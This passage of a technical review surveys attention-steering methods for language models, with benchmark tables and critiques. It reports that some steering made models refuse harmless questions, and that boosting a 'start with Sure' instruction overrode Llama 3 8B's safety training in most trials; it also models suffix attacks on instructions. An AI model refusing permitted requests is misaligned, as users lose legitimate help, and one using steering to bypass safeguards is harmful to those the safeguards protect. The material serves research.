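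Tian and Zhang developed Selective Prompt Anchoring for programming because they found that code models attend less to the user's request as they write more code. On HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, the method raised the score of the 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder from 75.6% to 88.5%, above the unsteered 33-billion-parameter version (81.7%). The average gain across six models was about 7 points. Gains on two harder benchmarks averaged less than 2 points.

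Those figures come from a favourable set-up. The method was applied only when the model's first program had failed a test, so it could not break programs that already worked. Without that check, the average gain on HumanEval was 4.7 points. Still, having a second attempt does not explain the whole gain. In a separate comparison, letting a model debug its program from the error messages gained 4.2 points, while anchoring gained 7.7.

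Marking the whole description of a problem gained 5.5 points on HumanEval, compared with 3.7 for marking only the words that human programmers considered important. Tian and Zhang suggest that a model needs different parts of the description at different moments, and that unremarkable tokens such as separators also carry useful signals. *Attention-Aligned Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) later applied the method to long chains of reasoning and found that it worked better when the marked tokens and the steering strength changed as the reasoning progressed.

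### Three rules in one formula

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost change the attention weights directly. PASTA multiplies weights, while SpotLight and InstABoost add to scores, but the operations are equivalent. Suppose a method multiplies the weight of each token $j$ by $m_j$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Since each weight is proportional to $e^{s_{ij}}$, and $m_j = e^{\ln m_j}$,

$$\alpha'_{ij} = \frac{m_j\,\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_n m_n\,\alpha_{in}} = \frac{e^{\,s_{ij} + \ln m_j}}{\sum_n e^{\,s_{in} + \ln m_n}}$$

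Multiplying a weight by $m_j$ therefore does the same as adding $\ln m_j$ to the score. (Zhang and colleagues advise against adding a constant to the weights themselves, because a large one would make the marked tokens' weights nearly equal and lose the differences between them.)

Only the size of the boost relative to the unmarked text matters. If the marked text holds a share $p$ of a head's attention and the method multiplies it by $M$ relative to everything else, the new share is

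$$p' = \frac{Mp}{Mp + 1 - p}$$

PASTA multiplies the attention weights of all unmarked tokens by 0.01, but only in selected heads. After rescaling, this is equivalent to boosting the marked text by a factor of $M = 100$. Zhang and colleagues chose to scale down the unmarked tokens rather than scale up the marked ones because they considered it numerically more stable. They advise against a factor of zero, which would stop those heads from attending to the rest of the prompt.

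*Spotlight Your Instructions* (Venkateswaran and Contractor, 2025) introduces SpotLight, a method from IBM that sets a target share $T$ of attention for the marked text. Only when the marked text's share $p$ in a head is below $T$, SpotLight adds $\ln(T/p)$ to the marked tokens' scores, which multiplies their attention weights by $M = T/p$ before normalization.

InstABoost, from Guardieiro and colleagues, adds the same constant $B$ to the marked tokens' scores in every head and layer, so $M = e^B$.

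The table shows what each rule does to the head in the "Answer in English" example, where the remaining text includes the question.

| Rule | $M$ | System instruction | Request for French | Remaining text | Head pushes toward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | French, 0.30 |
| SpotLight, target 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.27 | French, 0.18 |
| InstABoost, multiplier 5 | 5 | 0.56 | 0.28 | 0.17 | English, 0.28 |
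| PASTA, factor 0.01 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.01 | English, 0.94 |

SpotLight misses its own target here, with 0.27 instead of 0.3. Multiplying 0.2 by 1.5 does give 0.3, but the other tokens still hold 0.8, so the weights now sum to 1.1. Softmax divides everything by that total, and 0.3 divided by 1.1 is 0.27. In general,

$$p' = \frac{T}{1 + T - p}$$

which lies between $T/(1+T)$ and $T$, as Venkateswaran and Contractor prove. To reach 0.3 exactly, the multiplier would have to be $T(1-p)/\big(p(1-T)\big)$, or 1.71. The shortfall is small at the target of 0.1 that they use in their experiments, since the share then ends up at 0.091 or more. But even a target close to 1 would give the marked text only about half the attention in a head that had been ignoring it.

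In any single head, each rule could produce the same weights as the others with a suitable setting. They differ in how they treat heads that start with different shares:

| Share before | SpotLight, target 0.3 | InstABoost, multiplier 5 | PASTA, factor 0.01 (if selected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.005 | 0.09 |
| 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.99 |

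SpotLight raises attention to the instruction to nearly the same level in every head where it was low, including heads that almost ignored the instruction and were presumably doing something else. InstABoost barely changes those heads, and its largest absolute increases are in heads that already gave the instruction a fair amount of attention. PASTA boosts attention so strongly that its effect has to be limited by choosing which heads to boost.

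None of the formulas makes an exception for attention sinks. If the marked text starts at the first token of the prompt, the marked share may include the sink. Much of InstABoost's boost would then go to a token that contributes little, and SpotLight might do nothing because the share is already above its target.

### PASTA

PASTA (Post-hoc Attention Steering Approach) chooses which attention heads to steer by testing each one. For each of several tasks, it steers one head at a time on about 1,000 training examples and measures how well the model does. It then ranks the heads on each task and keeps those that rank near the top on all of them. In LLaMA-7B, 53 of the 1,024 heads ranked in the top 400 on every task, and 86 ranked in the top 500.

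The search takes one run of the model per head and example, as *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) points out. With 1,024 heads and 1,000 examples, each task needs about a million runs. Li, Niu and colleagues report that the original search took about two hours in their experiments, compared with one or two minutes for their own way of choosing heads. A developer has to run the search only once per model if the chosen heads also work on new tasks.

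Zhang and colleagues tested PASTA on the JSON, pronoun, occupation and CounterFact tasks described earlier. The first three use short biographies from BiasBios, a dataset other researchers built to study gender bias.

In the occupation task, listed below as BiasBios, the marked first sentence names the occupation, but later sentences about the person's career can mislead the model. An answer counts as correct if the model gives the right occupation the highest probability among 28 candidates.

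A typical CounterFact prompt says that Kevin Garnett used to be a professional basketball player but is now a baseball player, and then asks about his profession. The marked text is the new fact. The main measure is how often the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, so guessing would score 50%.

The table gives the 2023 results for LLaMA-7B in percent. The average also includes stricter measures for some tasks, such as whether the JSON contains the right occupation.

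| Method | Valid JSON | Pronouns | BiasBios | CounterFact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 60.0 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 58.5 | 67.3 |
| Asterisks around marked text | 18.6 | 39.1 | 90.6 | 57.7 | 49.4 |
| Three worked examples in prompt | 84.9 | 59.1 | 88.8 | 87.5 | 73.5 |
| PASTA, heads chosen on other tasks | 88.2 | 83.7 | 93.5 | 98.8 | 85.9 |
| PASTA, test task included in choice | 96.6 | 96.4 | 95.3 | 99.6 | 95.5 |

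Zhang and colleagues report a headline gain of 22 points over prompts with worked examples. That figure comes from the last row, whose method needs labelled data from the task at hand. When the heads are chosen on other tasks, the gain is about 12 points.

The other tasks weren't very different, either. Three of the four use the same biographies, so most of these results show that the chosen heads also work for a new instruction about familiar text. Only CounterFact uses different text, and heads chosen without it raised its score from 58.5% to 98.8%. But the prompt contains only two candidate answers, and PASTA gives one of them a hundred times more weight relative to the other. The near-perfect score shows that the steered heads affect the answer, though it provides little evidence about harder conflicts, where nobody has marked the right answer.

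The results also show clear over-focus, where a model attends so much to an instruction that it neglects the question or context. When the heads were chosen on other tasks, LLaMA-7B produced valid JSON more often, but the share of replies that named the right occupation in valid JSON fell from 54.9% to 49.1%. The drop was larger for GPT-J. When the test task was included in choosing the heads, its valid JSON rose from 28.8% to 91.5%, but its right answers fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

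The effect depends heavily on which heads are steered. When Zhang and colleagues steered heads chosen for their performance on the JSON task alone, GPT-J produced valid JSON 85.7% of the time and the right occupation 79.4% of the time. Steering all heads in LLaMA-7B gave worse results on this task than no steering. Steering more heads made the model follow instructions more closely up to a point, but the quality of the answers eventually fell, so the researchers recommend steering 50 to 150 heads.

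LLaMA-7B and GPT-J are old models without instruction training, so they had a lot of room to improve. Later tests on newer models have been less favourable. In one 2026 rerun, the recommended factor of 0.01 lowered scores on an instruction-following benchmark.

### SpotLight

SpotLight steers all attention heads, so there is no need to search for which ones to steer. The amount of steering depends on the share of attention the marked text already receives. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested it on seven instruction-trained models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, always with a target share of 0.1.

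Their main benchmark, IFEval, contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. The original prompts mix the instructions with the task. Venkateswaran and Contractor had another model move the instructions into a list at the end, which they then marked, so their scores aren't comparable with ordinary IFEval scores. HotpotQA questions require combining two facts. Each prompt has ten paragraphs, and they marked the two supporting facts. The table shows the percentage of IFEval prompts in which the model followed every instruction and the percentage of HotpotQA answers that were exactly correct.

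| Model | IFEval: none | PASTA | SpotLight | HotpotQA: none | PASTA | SpotLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 42 | 42 | 53 | 43 | 44 | 49 |
| Mistral 7B | 35 | 32 | 40 | 36 | 38 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50 | 54 | 52 | 50 | 58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42 | 44 | 51 | 54 | 54 | 59 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 41 | 42 | 48 | 48 | 51 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 45 | 45 | 54 | 59 | 62 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49 | 52 | 55 | 61 | 63 | 63 |

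SpotLight improved every model on both tests, by an average of about 8 points on IFEval and 4 on HotpotQA. The relative gain averages about 18% on IFEval and more than 30% on ManyIFEval, a harder version with ten instructions per prompt. The ManyIFEval gain is from a low base, however. Llama 3.1 8B followed all ten instructions in 16% of prompts without steering and in 23% with it. Llama 3.1 70B gained as much as the 8B version. On HotpotQA, the two relevant facts were marked in advance, and in practice a user often wouldn't know which facts to mark.

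Models tend to follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on. In a test with five user turns and five standing instructions, accuracy fell by an average of 18.2% over the conversation without steering and by 9.3% with SpotLight. A user can get much of this benefit without access to the model's attention by repeating the instructions at every turn. When Venkateswaran and Contractor did this, the drop shrank from about 20% to about 5%. SpotLight without repetition still scored higher than the unsteered model, and combining SpotLight with repetition also worked well.

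A high attention target can make a model refuse more harmless questions. In one test, the system prompt listed forbidden topics and told the model to reply "I cannot answer" to questions about them. SpotLight increased the use of that exact reply by 9.7% on average, and by 28.3% in Llama 3.1 8B. At the standard target, the models still answered most harmless questions that sounded dangerous. At higher targets, they refused more of the harmful questions, but also noticeably more of the harmless ones. PASTA made Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse every harmless question.

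Venkateswaran and Contractor also tried steering fewer heads in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering one head, or all heads in one layer, often gave worse results than no steering. Steering the same-numbered head in every layer gave better results than no steering. This is odd if heads are specialists, because head 5 in one layer has no particular relation to head 5 in the next. The result suggests that spreading the boost over many layers matters more than finding the right heads, at least for a mild boost.

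Another of their experiments compared SpotLight with a version that scales the attention weights after softmax until they match the target. This version did worse, especially at high targets, and they attribute this to the scaling disrupting the structure of the attention distribution. That can't be the reason if the weights still sum to one, because scaling the weights is then equivalent to adding to the scores before softmax. A more likely explanation is that this version actually reached its target, and so boosted attention more than SpotLight did.

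### InstABoost and competing rules

InstABoost uses the simplest of these rules, adding a constant to the scores of the instruction's tokens throughout the model. It doesn't need to search for heads or measure the tokens' current share of attention. Because the constant is known in advance, attention code that works in blocks could add it to each block of scores without building the full table. *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of bias to draw a driving model's attention to particular vehicles, counts this as an advantage over PASTA. Zeng and colleagues disagree, classing all attention steering as incompatible with this faster code. Both can be right, because compatibility depends on whether the software accepts such a bias.

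Guardieiro and colleagues justify the rule with a theory of how instructions and context compete. It builds on Logicbreaks, a framework that treats a transformer layer as applying if-then rules. The model holds a list of facts, each either true (1) or false (0). When all of a rule's conditions are true, the rule applies and adds its conclusion to the list. Some rules come from the instruction, and competing rules come from everything else, including the user's question, the context and the model's earlier steps.

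The theory makes several simplifying assumptions. All rules that apply have the same attention score before the boost, and rules that don't apply have much lower scores. Every rule writes its conclusion with the same strength $\mu$. The bias is too small to raise the score of a rule that doesn't apply to that of one that does. After each step, the model rounds values of at most 1/3 down to false and values of at least 2/3 up to true.

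Suppose $m$ instruction rules and $k$ competing rules apply, and let $M = e^B$ be the boost. Each instruction rule then gets a share $M/D$ of the attention and each competing rule gets $1/D$, where

$$D = Mm + k$$

Guardieiro and colleagues prove this up to an error that shrinks exponentially as the gap between the two groups of scores grows. Each of the instruction's rules therefore writes to the list with strength $\mu M/D$, and each competing rule writes with strength $\mu/D$.

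An attack in this model is a competing rule with an unusually strong conclusion, of size $\kappa$. To erase a true fact, the attack has to pull its value from 1 down to 1/3, so $\kappa\mu/D$ must be at least 2/3. Forcing a false fact to become true requires the same push in the other direction. In both cases the attack needs

$$\kappa \ge \frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{D}{\mu}$$

Boosting increases $D$, so the attack has to be stronger. An attack can also cancel the conclusion of an instruction rule before it takes effect. It then has to overcome the instruction's own push, which needs

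$$\kappa \ge M - \frac{D}{3\mu}$$

Over-focus follows from the same arithmetic. A useful competing rule, such as one that draws the answer out of the user's question, has a conclusion of size 1, so it can turn on a new fact by itself only if $\mu/D$ is at least 2/3. As $M$ grows, $D$ grows and $\mu/D$ shrinks, until the model no longer draws the conclusion. The output then obeys the instruction but leaves out what the user wanted.

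For example, take two instruction rules, six competing rules and $\mu = 12$, and ignore the small error.

| Boost $M$ | Push of a useful rule (needs 0.67) | Attack needed to erase or force a fact | Attack needed to cancel an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.44 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 1.44 | 9.28 |

Useful rules still work at a boost of 5 but stop working at 10. At 5, an attack needs almost six times its original strength to cancel the instruction.

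Boosting attention to an instruction helps a great deal against attacks that cancel it, while leaving useful context intact. The boost helps much less against attacks that erase or force facts, because these succeed under the same condition as a useful rule, with $\kappa$ in place of 1. As long as useful rules work, the guarantee therefore covers only attacks weaker than one ordinary rule. A bias on the instruction suppresses all other text equally, whether it is a malicious sentence or the user's question.

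The theory also predicts that the benefit fades in long texts. With $m$ instruction rules, $k$ competing rules and a boost of $M$, the attack needed to erase or force a fact grows by a factor of $(Mm + k)/(m + k)$. For two instruction rules and a boost of 5, the required attack doubles when there are six competing rules but grows by only 8% when there are 98. Each earlier step of the model counts as a competing rule, so $k$ rises as the output gets longer.

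It is unclear how much of this theory applies to real language models. The theory has one attention operation per step, while Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads. The theory also assumes that all relevant rules have equal scores and equal strength, but real value vectors differ greatly in length and direction. Treating an instruction's tokens as a set of logical rules is only an analogy, and Guardieiro and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only simple if-then rules.

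### Tests of the theory and of over-focus

Guardieiro and colleagues tested the predictions on a small transformer trained to solve logic problems of this kind. They added suffixes known to make the model forget facts or suppress rules, and repeated them to strengthen the attack. With a larger bias, it took more repetitions to cause either failure. Suffixes meant to force facts didn't reliably produce the intended error. They made the output depend less and less on the original problem, and a larger bias slowed this effect.

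These results support what the theory predicts about attacks, in a model trained on the task that the theory describes. They hardly test what it predicts about over-focus, because the experiment never reached a bias at which useful rules stopped working. Without an attack, accuracy fell only from 99.6% to 99.3% as the bias rose from 0 to 2.5 (a multiplier of about 12).

Experiments on Llama 3 8B Instruct come closer to practice. Guardieiro and colleagues compared the methods on 15 tasks, each with a short instruction as the marked text. The table shows the share of successful responses by type of task. (They also compared InstABoost with steering vectors, which a later section takes up.)

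| Task type | Instruction only | PASTA | SpotLight | InstABoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power or wealth | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Expressing an emotion | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Complying with harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.59 |
| Answering questions correctly | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Avoiding toxic text | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

InstABoost was the most dependable of the three, but it didn't improve on the plain instruction for questions or toxicity. PASTA was at a disadvantage because its factor stayed fixed at 0.01, while Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strength of the other two methods on each task.

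In the test on harmful requests, the marked instruction was to start with "Sure" and answer even if the response might be harmful. This instruction never worked on its own, but boosting attention to it overcame the model's safety training more than half the time. Attention steering strengthens whatever text someone marks, so anyone who can run an open model can use it to weaken safeguards as easily as a developer can use it to enforce them.

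Over-focus appeared most clearly with SpotLight. Asked to define art while expressing sadness, the model gave a sad answer at a target of 0.2. At 0.4, it wrote only about sadness and ignored the question. With InstABoost, the model still answered the question at a multiplier of 19, near the top of the range that Guardieiro and colleagues tried.

They attribute SpotLight's failure to the suppression of useful rules and prove a condition under which it must occur. The proof assumes that the instruction's share of attention ends up at or above the target, but SpotLight's formula never raises it above the target and usually leaves it below. In the head from the example prompt, a multiplier of 19 would give the instruction 0.83 of the attention, while SpotLight with a target of 0.4 would give it 0.33. If a large share in individual heads were the main cause of over-focus, InstABoost should have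 over-focused more than SpotLight did.

The difference between heads may explain it better. With a target of 0.4, SpotLight gives the instruction at least 0.29 of the attention in every head, even in heads that had attended mainly to the question. A multiplier of 19 would raise a share of 0.001 to only 0.02, so those heads could still attend mainly to the question. Researchers could test this explanation by setting both methods to the same average share of attention and comparing how often the model ignores the question.

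## Directing attention to evidence in long documents

PASTA, SpotLight and InstABoost all need someone to mark the important text, but a user who gives a model twenty documents and a question usually doesn't know which document has the answer. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to find the relevant text automatically. The simplest method relies on the finding that models use text at some positions in a long prompt better than at others.

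### The middle of a long prompt

Language models often make better use of information at the beginning and end of a long prompt than of information in the middle. Researchers call this "lost in the middle", after the 2023 paper that described it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* that GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the one relevant document moved to the middle.

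In their own tests of newer models, the effect was much smaller. They put the document with the answer at five different positions among 20 documents and compared accuracy at the best and worst positions. In English, the gap was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 2.1 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With 500 questions per language, a two-point gap could easily be chance. Some gaps were larger in other languages (6.2 points for DeepSeek-V4 in Arabic). Accuracy varied less across positions when the DeepSeek models reasoned at length before answering. The other 19 documents were chosen at random, which made the test easier because few of them would have looked like plausible sources.

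Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* that the effect can still be very large when the surrounding text resembles the target. They put a school mathematics problem in the middle or at the end of a long prompt and filled the rest with other text. With 8,000 tokens of encyclopedia and news text, none of the five models in their first round lost more than 4 points when the problem was in the middle. With 64,000 tokens of other mathematics problems and their solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the problems placed at the end and 8% of those placed in the middle.

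Three of the four newer models tested lost at most 4 points in that condition. But when the surrounding problems had no solutions, all four lost between 16 and 56 points. In the first round, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a surrounding problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. Part of this may be confusion about the task, because the target problem doesn't stand out when the problems around it are also unsolved. Each condition also had only 50 problems.

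These results suggest that recent models can use relevant text in the middle of a prompt well when there is no distracting text there. Correcting for position may not help much when other passages look just as relevant.

The cause of the bias is less clear. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues that deep transformers favour the beginning and end of a text even before training. In Qwen2-0.5B, the dip in the middle became relatively deeper during training. The small gaps in larger models show that such a bias doesn't have to reduce accuracy much.

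### Subtracting the effect of position

In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) looked for the cause in attention weights. They gave Vicuna-7B, an open model based on Llama 2, 20 documents and averaged its attention to each one over all heads and layers. Documents near the beginning and end received the most attention, even after the researchers shuffled them. But a document in the middle received more attention when it contained the answer. Attention therefore seemed to depend on a document's relevance as well as its position, with a bias towards the beginning and end.

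Their correction assumes that the attention on document $x$ at position $k$ is a sum of two parts, its relevance and a bias that depends only on position:

$$A(x, k) = r(x) + b(k) + \text{noise}$$

To estimate the bias, the method puts the same meaningless dummy document at each position and records how much attention it gets. Subtracting this from the attention on the real document at the same position removes $b(k)$. This leaves the real document's relevance minus the dummy's relevance, which is the same at every position.

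Suppose a prompt has three documents of equal length, the second contains the answer, and the three together hold all of the attention. The numbers are invented:

| Document | Attention | Dummy's attention at that position | Difference | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Third | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The second document gets the least attention, but its attention exceeds its dummy's by the most. To turn the differences into new shares, the method divides them by a temperature (here 0.05) and applies softmax. It then multiplies the attention weight of every token in the second document by 0.69/0.25, or about 2.8, and scales down the weights in the other two documents to keep the total the same. At a temperature of 0.5, the new shares would be 0.31, 0.37 and 0.32, and the correction would do little more than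 flatten the attention.

Adding the two parts is a rough approximation. A position bias in the attention scores would multiply the weights, so dividing by the dummy's attention may be more natural than subtracting it. Hsieh and colleagues found that both versions fit real prompts about equally well, with rank correlations of 0.76 for the sum and 0.75 for the product.

The correction made attention a much better indicator of which document contained the answer. With 20 documents and the answer in the middle, ordinary attention ranked the right document among the top three 21% of the time, slightly above the 15% expected from guessing. Corrected attention did so 68% of the time. Hsieh and colleagues then used the corrected values to change the model's attention. This raised accuracy with the answer in the middle by 6 to 15 percentage points on two question sets, in Vicuna and another 7-billion-parameter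 model. Accuracy improved in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question set, number of documents and answer position.

The method needs an extra run of the model for every position, so 20 documents require about 20 extra runs. It could also do harm when the edges really are more important, as in a news article that opens with the main facts.

*Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid the extra runs. An automated research system produced the paper, and human researchers reviewed it. The method estimates the bias from the documents already in the prompt, assuming that most are irrelevant. It then sorts the documents by corrected attention, with the most relevant at the end, before the model answers. On one version of Llama 2, the correction made no difference, because sorting by ordinary attention already gave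 94.8% accuracy. On another, which strongly favoured the end of the prompt, it raised accuracy from 47.2% to 55.8%. Sorting by ordinary attention five times reached 70.7%, so the correction closed only 37% of the gap. Even this gain may be overstated, because the system tuned the correction on the same questions it used for the test.

### AutoPASTA

A developer can ask the model which text matters instead of inferring relevance from attention. *Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) presents AutoPASTA, which first prompts the model to copy out the sentence that best supports an answer to the question. The copy may contain errors, so a small separate model compares it with every sentence in the document and picks the closest match. The main model then answers from the original prompt while PASTA's rule raises attention to that sentence. For questions that combine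 two facts, AutoPASTA selects one sentence for each fact.

In one such example, Vicuna-7B was asked for the length of the tidal estuary on which Branford, Connecticut, lies. With an ordinary prompt, it answered with the estuary's name, Long Island Sound, but with AutoPASTA it gave the length stated in the text, 110 miles.

AutoPASTA also shortens PASTA's search for heads. It first steers each layer as a whole, keeps up to six of the best, and then tests individual heads only in those layers. For a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, this takes 224 evaluations instead of 1,024.

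The table gives the percentage of answers that exactly matched a reference answer on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and on HotpotQA. The "repeated" column gives results for a prompt that repeats the chosen sentence after the document, without changing attention.

| Model and questions | Plain prompt | Repeated | AutoPASTA, heads chosen on same questions | AutoPASTA, heads chosen on other set |
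|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B, Natural Questions | 5.9 | 4.4 | 15.4 | 11.8 |
| Vicuna 7B, HotpotQA | 18.1 | 14.0 | 29.5 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 31.6 | 32.6 | 33.5 | 41.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.1 | 58.1 | 52.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, Natural Questions | 30.0 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 33.5 |
| Llama 3 70B, HotpotQA | 42.6 | 42.9 | 50.9 | 58.3 |

AutoPASTA beat both kinds of prompt every time, often by a wide margin, but some of the gain may have come from shorter answers as well as more accurate ones. With a plain prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Llama scored no higher than the 8-billion one, which suggests that exact match mostly penalised answers with extra words. Scores on a more lenient measure, which gives credit when only some of the words match, also rose, though by less in most cases.

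The two right-hand columns show how unreliable the search for heads is. The heads chosen on HotpotQA scored higher on both HotpotQA and Natural Questions with Llama 3 8B, while the heads chosen on Natural Questions scored higher on both with the 70B model. One search for each model therefore missed a set of heads that would have scored 6 to 8 points higher on the dataset used for that search.

Choosing the right sentence accounts for only about a fifth of Llama 3 8B's gain on HotpotQA. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also raised attention to the entire document, without choosing a sentence, and this took the model from 42.6% to 54.9%. Choosing sentences added another 3.2 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from attending more to the document as a whole and less to the rest of the prompt, which includes the question, the instructions and probably the attention sink at the start. The selected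 heads may simply have become more active.

### LLMSteer

AutoPASTA's choice of sentence depends on the question, so the model has to process the document again for each new question. This takes a lot of computation when many users ask about the same document. Gu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMSTEER*, measured about 2 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B to process 5,000 tokens, compared with 0.04 seconds when the keys and values were already in the cache.

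LLMSteer chooses what to emphasize before anyone asks a question. The model reads the document twice, each time after a slightly different opening instruction. In each layer, the method adds up the attention each token receives from the rest of the text and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Tokens on both lists get a larger attention weight from then on. The idea is that text that stands out under both instructions is probably important, whatever the question.

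Gu and colleagues tested this method on Llama 3.1 8B with 100 examples from each of three datasets. They highlight a rise in F1 score from 72.9 to 82.0. On average, the method closed 65.9% of the performance gap with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. It responded 1.4 to 4.8 times faster than AutoPASTA and scored higher on both reading datasets.

It is doubtful that LLMSteer finds evidence. Adding up the attention each token receives favours the start of the text, because a token can receive attention only from itself and later tokens. It also favours attention sinks, which would draw heavy attention under any instruction. The method beat the 70B model on GSM8K, one of the three datasets, although GSM8K consists of short mathematics problems with no long document to search. A version that used the question to choose tokens gained less, although knowing the question should make evidence easier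 to find. Gu and colleagues leave for future work an experiment that would separate the effect of steering from that of reading the text twice.

### Retrieval heads

AutoPASTA searches for useful heads by steering them and watching the results. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, identified heads by what they do. They hid a sentence in a long unrelated text, such as one recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park, and asked a question that only this sentence answered. As the model wrote its answer, they checked each head at every token. A head scored whenever the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was the same as the token the model was writing. Its retrieval score is the fraction of the sentence that it copied in this way:

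$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{|\text{tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied}|}{|\text{tokens of the hidden sentence}|}$$

Each head's score is an average over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. Only 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a retrieval head, and roughly half or more scored zero. Models trained further for longer texts or for chat kept nearly the same retrieval heads as the original, with correlations above 0.8. Between model families the correlation was below 0.1, so a list of heads for Llama would be useless for Qwen.

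Disabling the top 50 retrieval heads, about 5% of the total, brought every model's score below 50 out of 100 on the hidden-sentence test. Disabling random heads did much less damage. In a Mistral model, disabling retrieval heads also lowered F1 on questions about recent news articles by up to 23.1%. The model could still answer general-knowledge questions directly, but its written reasoning suffered, presumably because reasoning requires it to keep referring back to the question and to its own earlier steps.

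The test finds heads that copy words exactly, but it may miss heads that help a model paraphrase or combine facts. For exact copying, it is strong evidence that a few specialised heads matter most. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same score to try to improve models on long texts by optimising their retrieval heads.

The models' mistakes are also informative. When a model made up an answer, its retrieval heads were mostly attending to the first token, the usual attention sink. Raising attention to the whole document might help in this case, as it did in the AutoPASTA experiment. At other times, the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong passage, and the model copied from there. A boost to the whole document would leave that passage ahead, so the only remedy is to find the right one. (Editing keys is another way to raise attention to a chosen passage, and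 researchers have tested it on long documents too.)

### Detecting statements that the source doesn't support

A model can have the right document and still add details that aren't in it. Researchers call this contextual hallucination. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that it happens when a model attends too much to what it has just written. For each head, they computed a lookback ratio:

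$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\bar\alpha_{\text{context}}}{\bar\alpha_{\text{context}} + \bar\alpha_{\text{reply}}}$$

The two terms are the average attention weights per token on the source text and on the reply so far. A linear classifier takes the ratios of all 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B, averaged over a stretch of the reply, and predicts whether the source text supports that stretch. GPT-4o labelled the training data, and its labels agreed with human judgements 97% of the time in a small check.

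Chuang and colleagues scored the classifier on a scale where guessing gets 50 and perfect detection gets 100. Trained on question answering and tested on summaries, it scored 85.3 when someone had already separated the supported spans from the unsupported ones. It scored 66.1 on fixed windows of eight tokens, the only option while the model is still writing. Classifiers that used the model's hidden states scored 56 to 58 on those windows.

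Even a weak detector can be useful if it can choose among several candidates. Llama 2 generates eight versions of the next eight tokens, and the classifier picks the one that looks best supported. On XSum, a dataset of news articles to be summarised in one sentence, this raised the share of summaries without unsupported statements from 49.0% to 58.6%. The same procedure with hidden-state classifiers gave no improvement, so the gain didn't come from generating extra candidates alone.

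Chuang and colleagues' detector only reads the attention weights, so it needs attention to correlate with unsupported statements, but not to cause them. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* later questioned even that correlation in models that take images as well as text. It argues that attention alone doesn't reliably separate hallucinated from correct output, and combines attention with gradients.

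Chuang and colleagues also applied the original detector to the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, after fitting a mapping from that model's 1,600 heads to the smaller model's 1,024. The detector raised the larger model's share of supported summaries by 3.2 points. *LEMON* (2026), the most recent follow-up, learns from attention maps and is meant to monitor new models for misbehaviour without retraining.

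### Gradient-guided attention map editing

Writing eight versions of everything is slow. Wang, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-guided Attention Map Editing*, use a similar classifier to change attention instead. Their method, GAME, lets the model write eight tokens and checks them. If the classifier's score is too low, the model rewrites them with edited attention scores:

$$s'_i = s_i + \eta\,\Delta\,b_i, \qquad b_i = \frac{1}{i}$$

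Here $i$ is the token's position from the start of the prompt and $\eta$ sets the strength. For each head, $\Delta$ is 1 if the classifier's gradient indicates that more attention to the source would raise the score, −1 if it indicates that more attention would lower it, and 0 if it indicates little difference. If several attempts fail, the method keeps the best of them.

GAME raised the share of Llama 2 7B's XSum summaries with no unsupported statements from 49.0% to 59.0%, and raised accuracy on two question sets by 2 and 3 points. Each summary took 2.7 seconds, compared with 18.9 for Lookback Lens. Applying the edit to all heads in the same direction raised the XSum share to only 53.9%, so the choice of direction mattered.

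The details make it less clear why GAME works. For a linear classifier, the sign of a head's gradient is the sign of that head's coefficient, which doesn't change from text to text. $\Delta$ is therefore a fixed list of which heads to push in which direction, apart from a cutoff that removes heads with small gradients.

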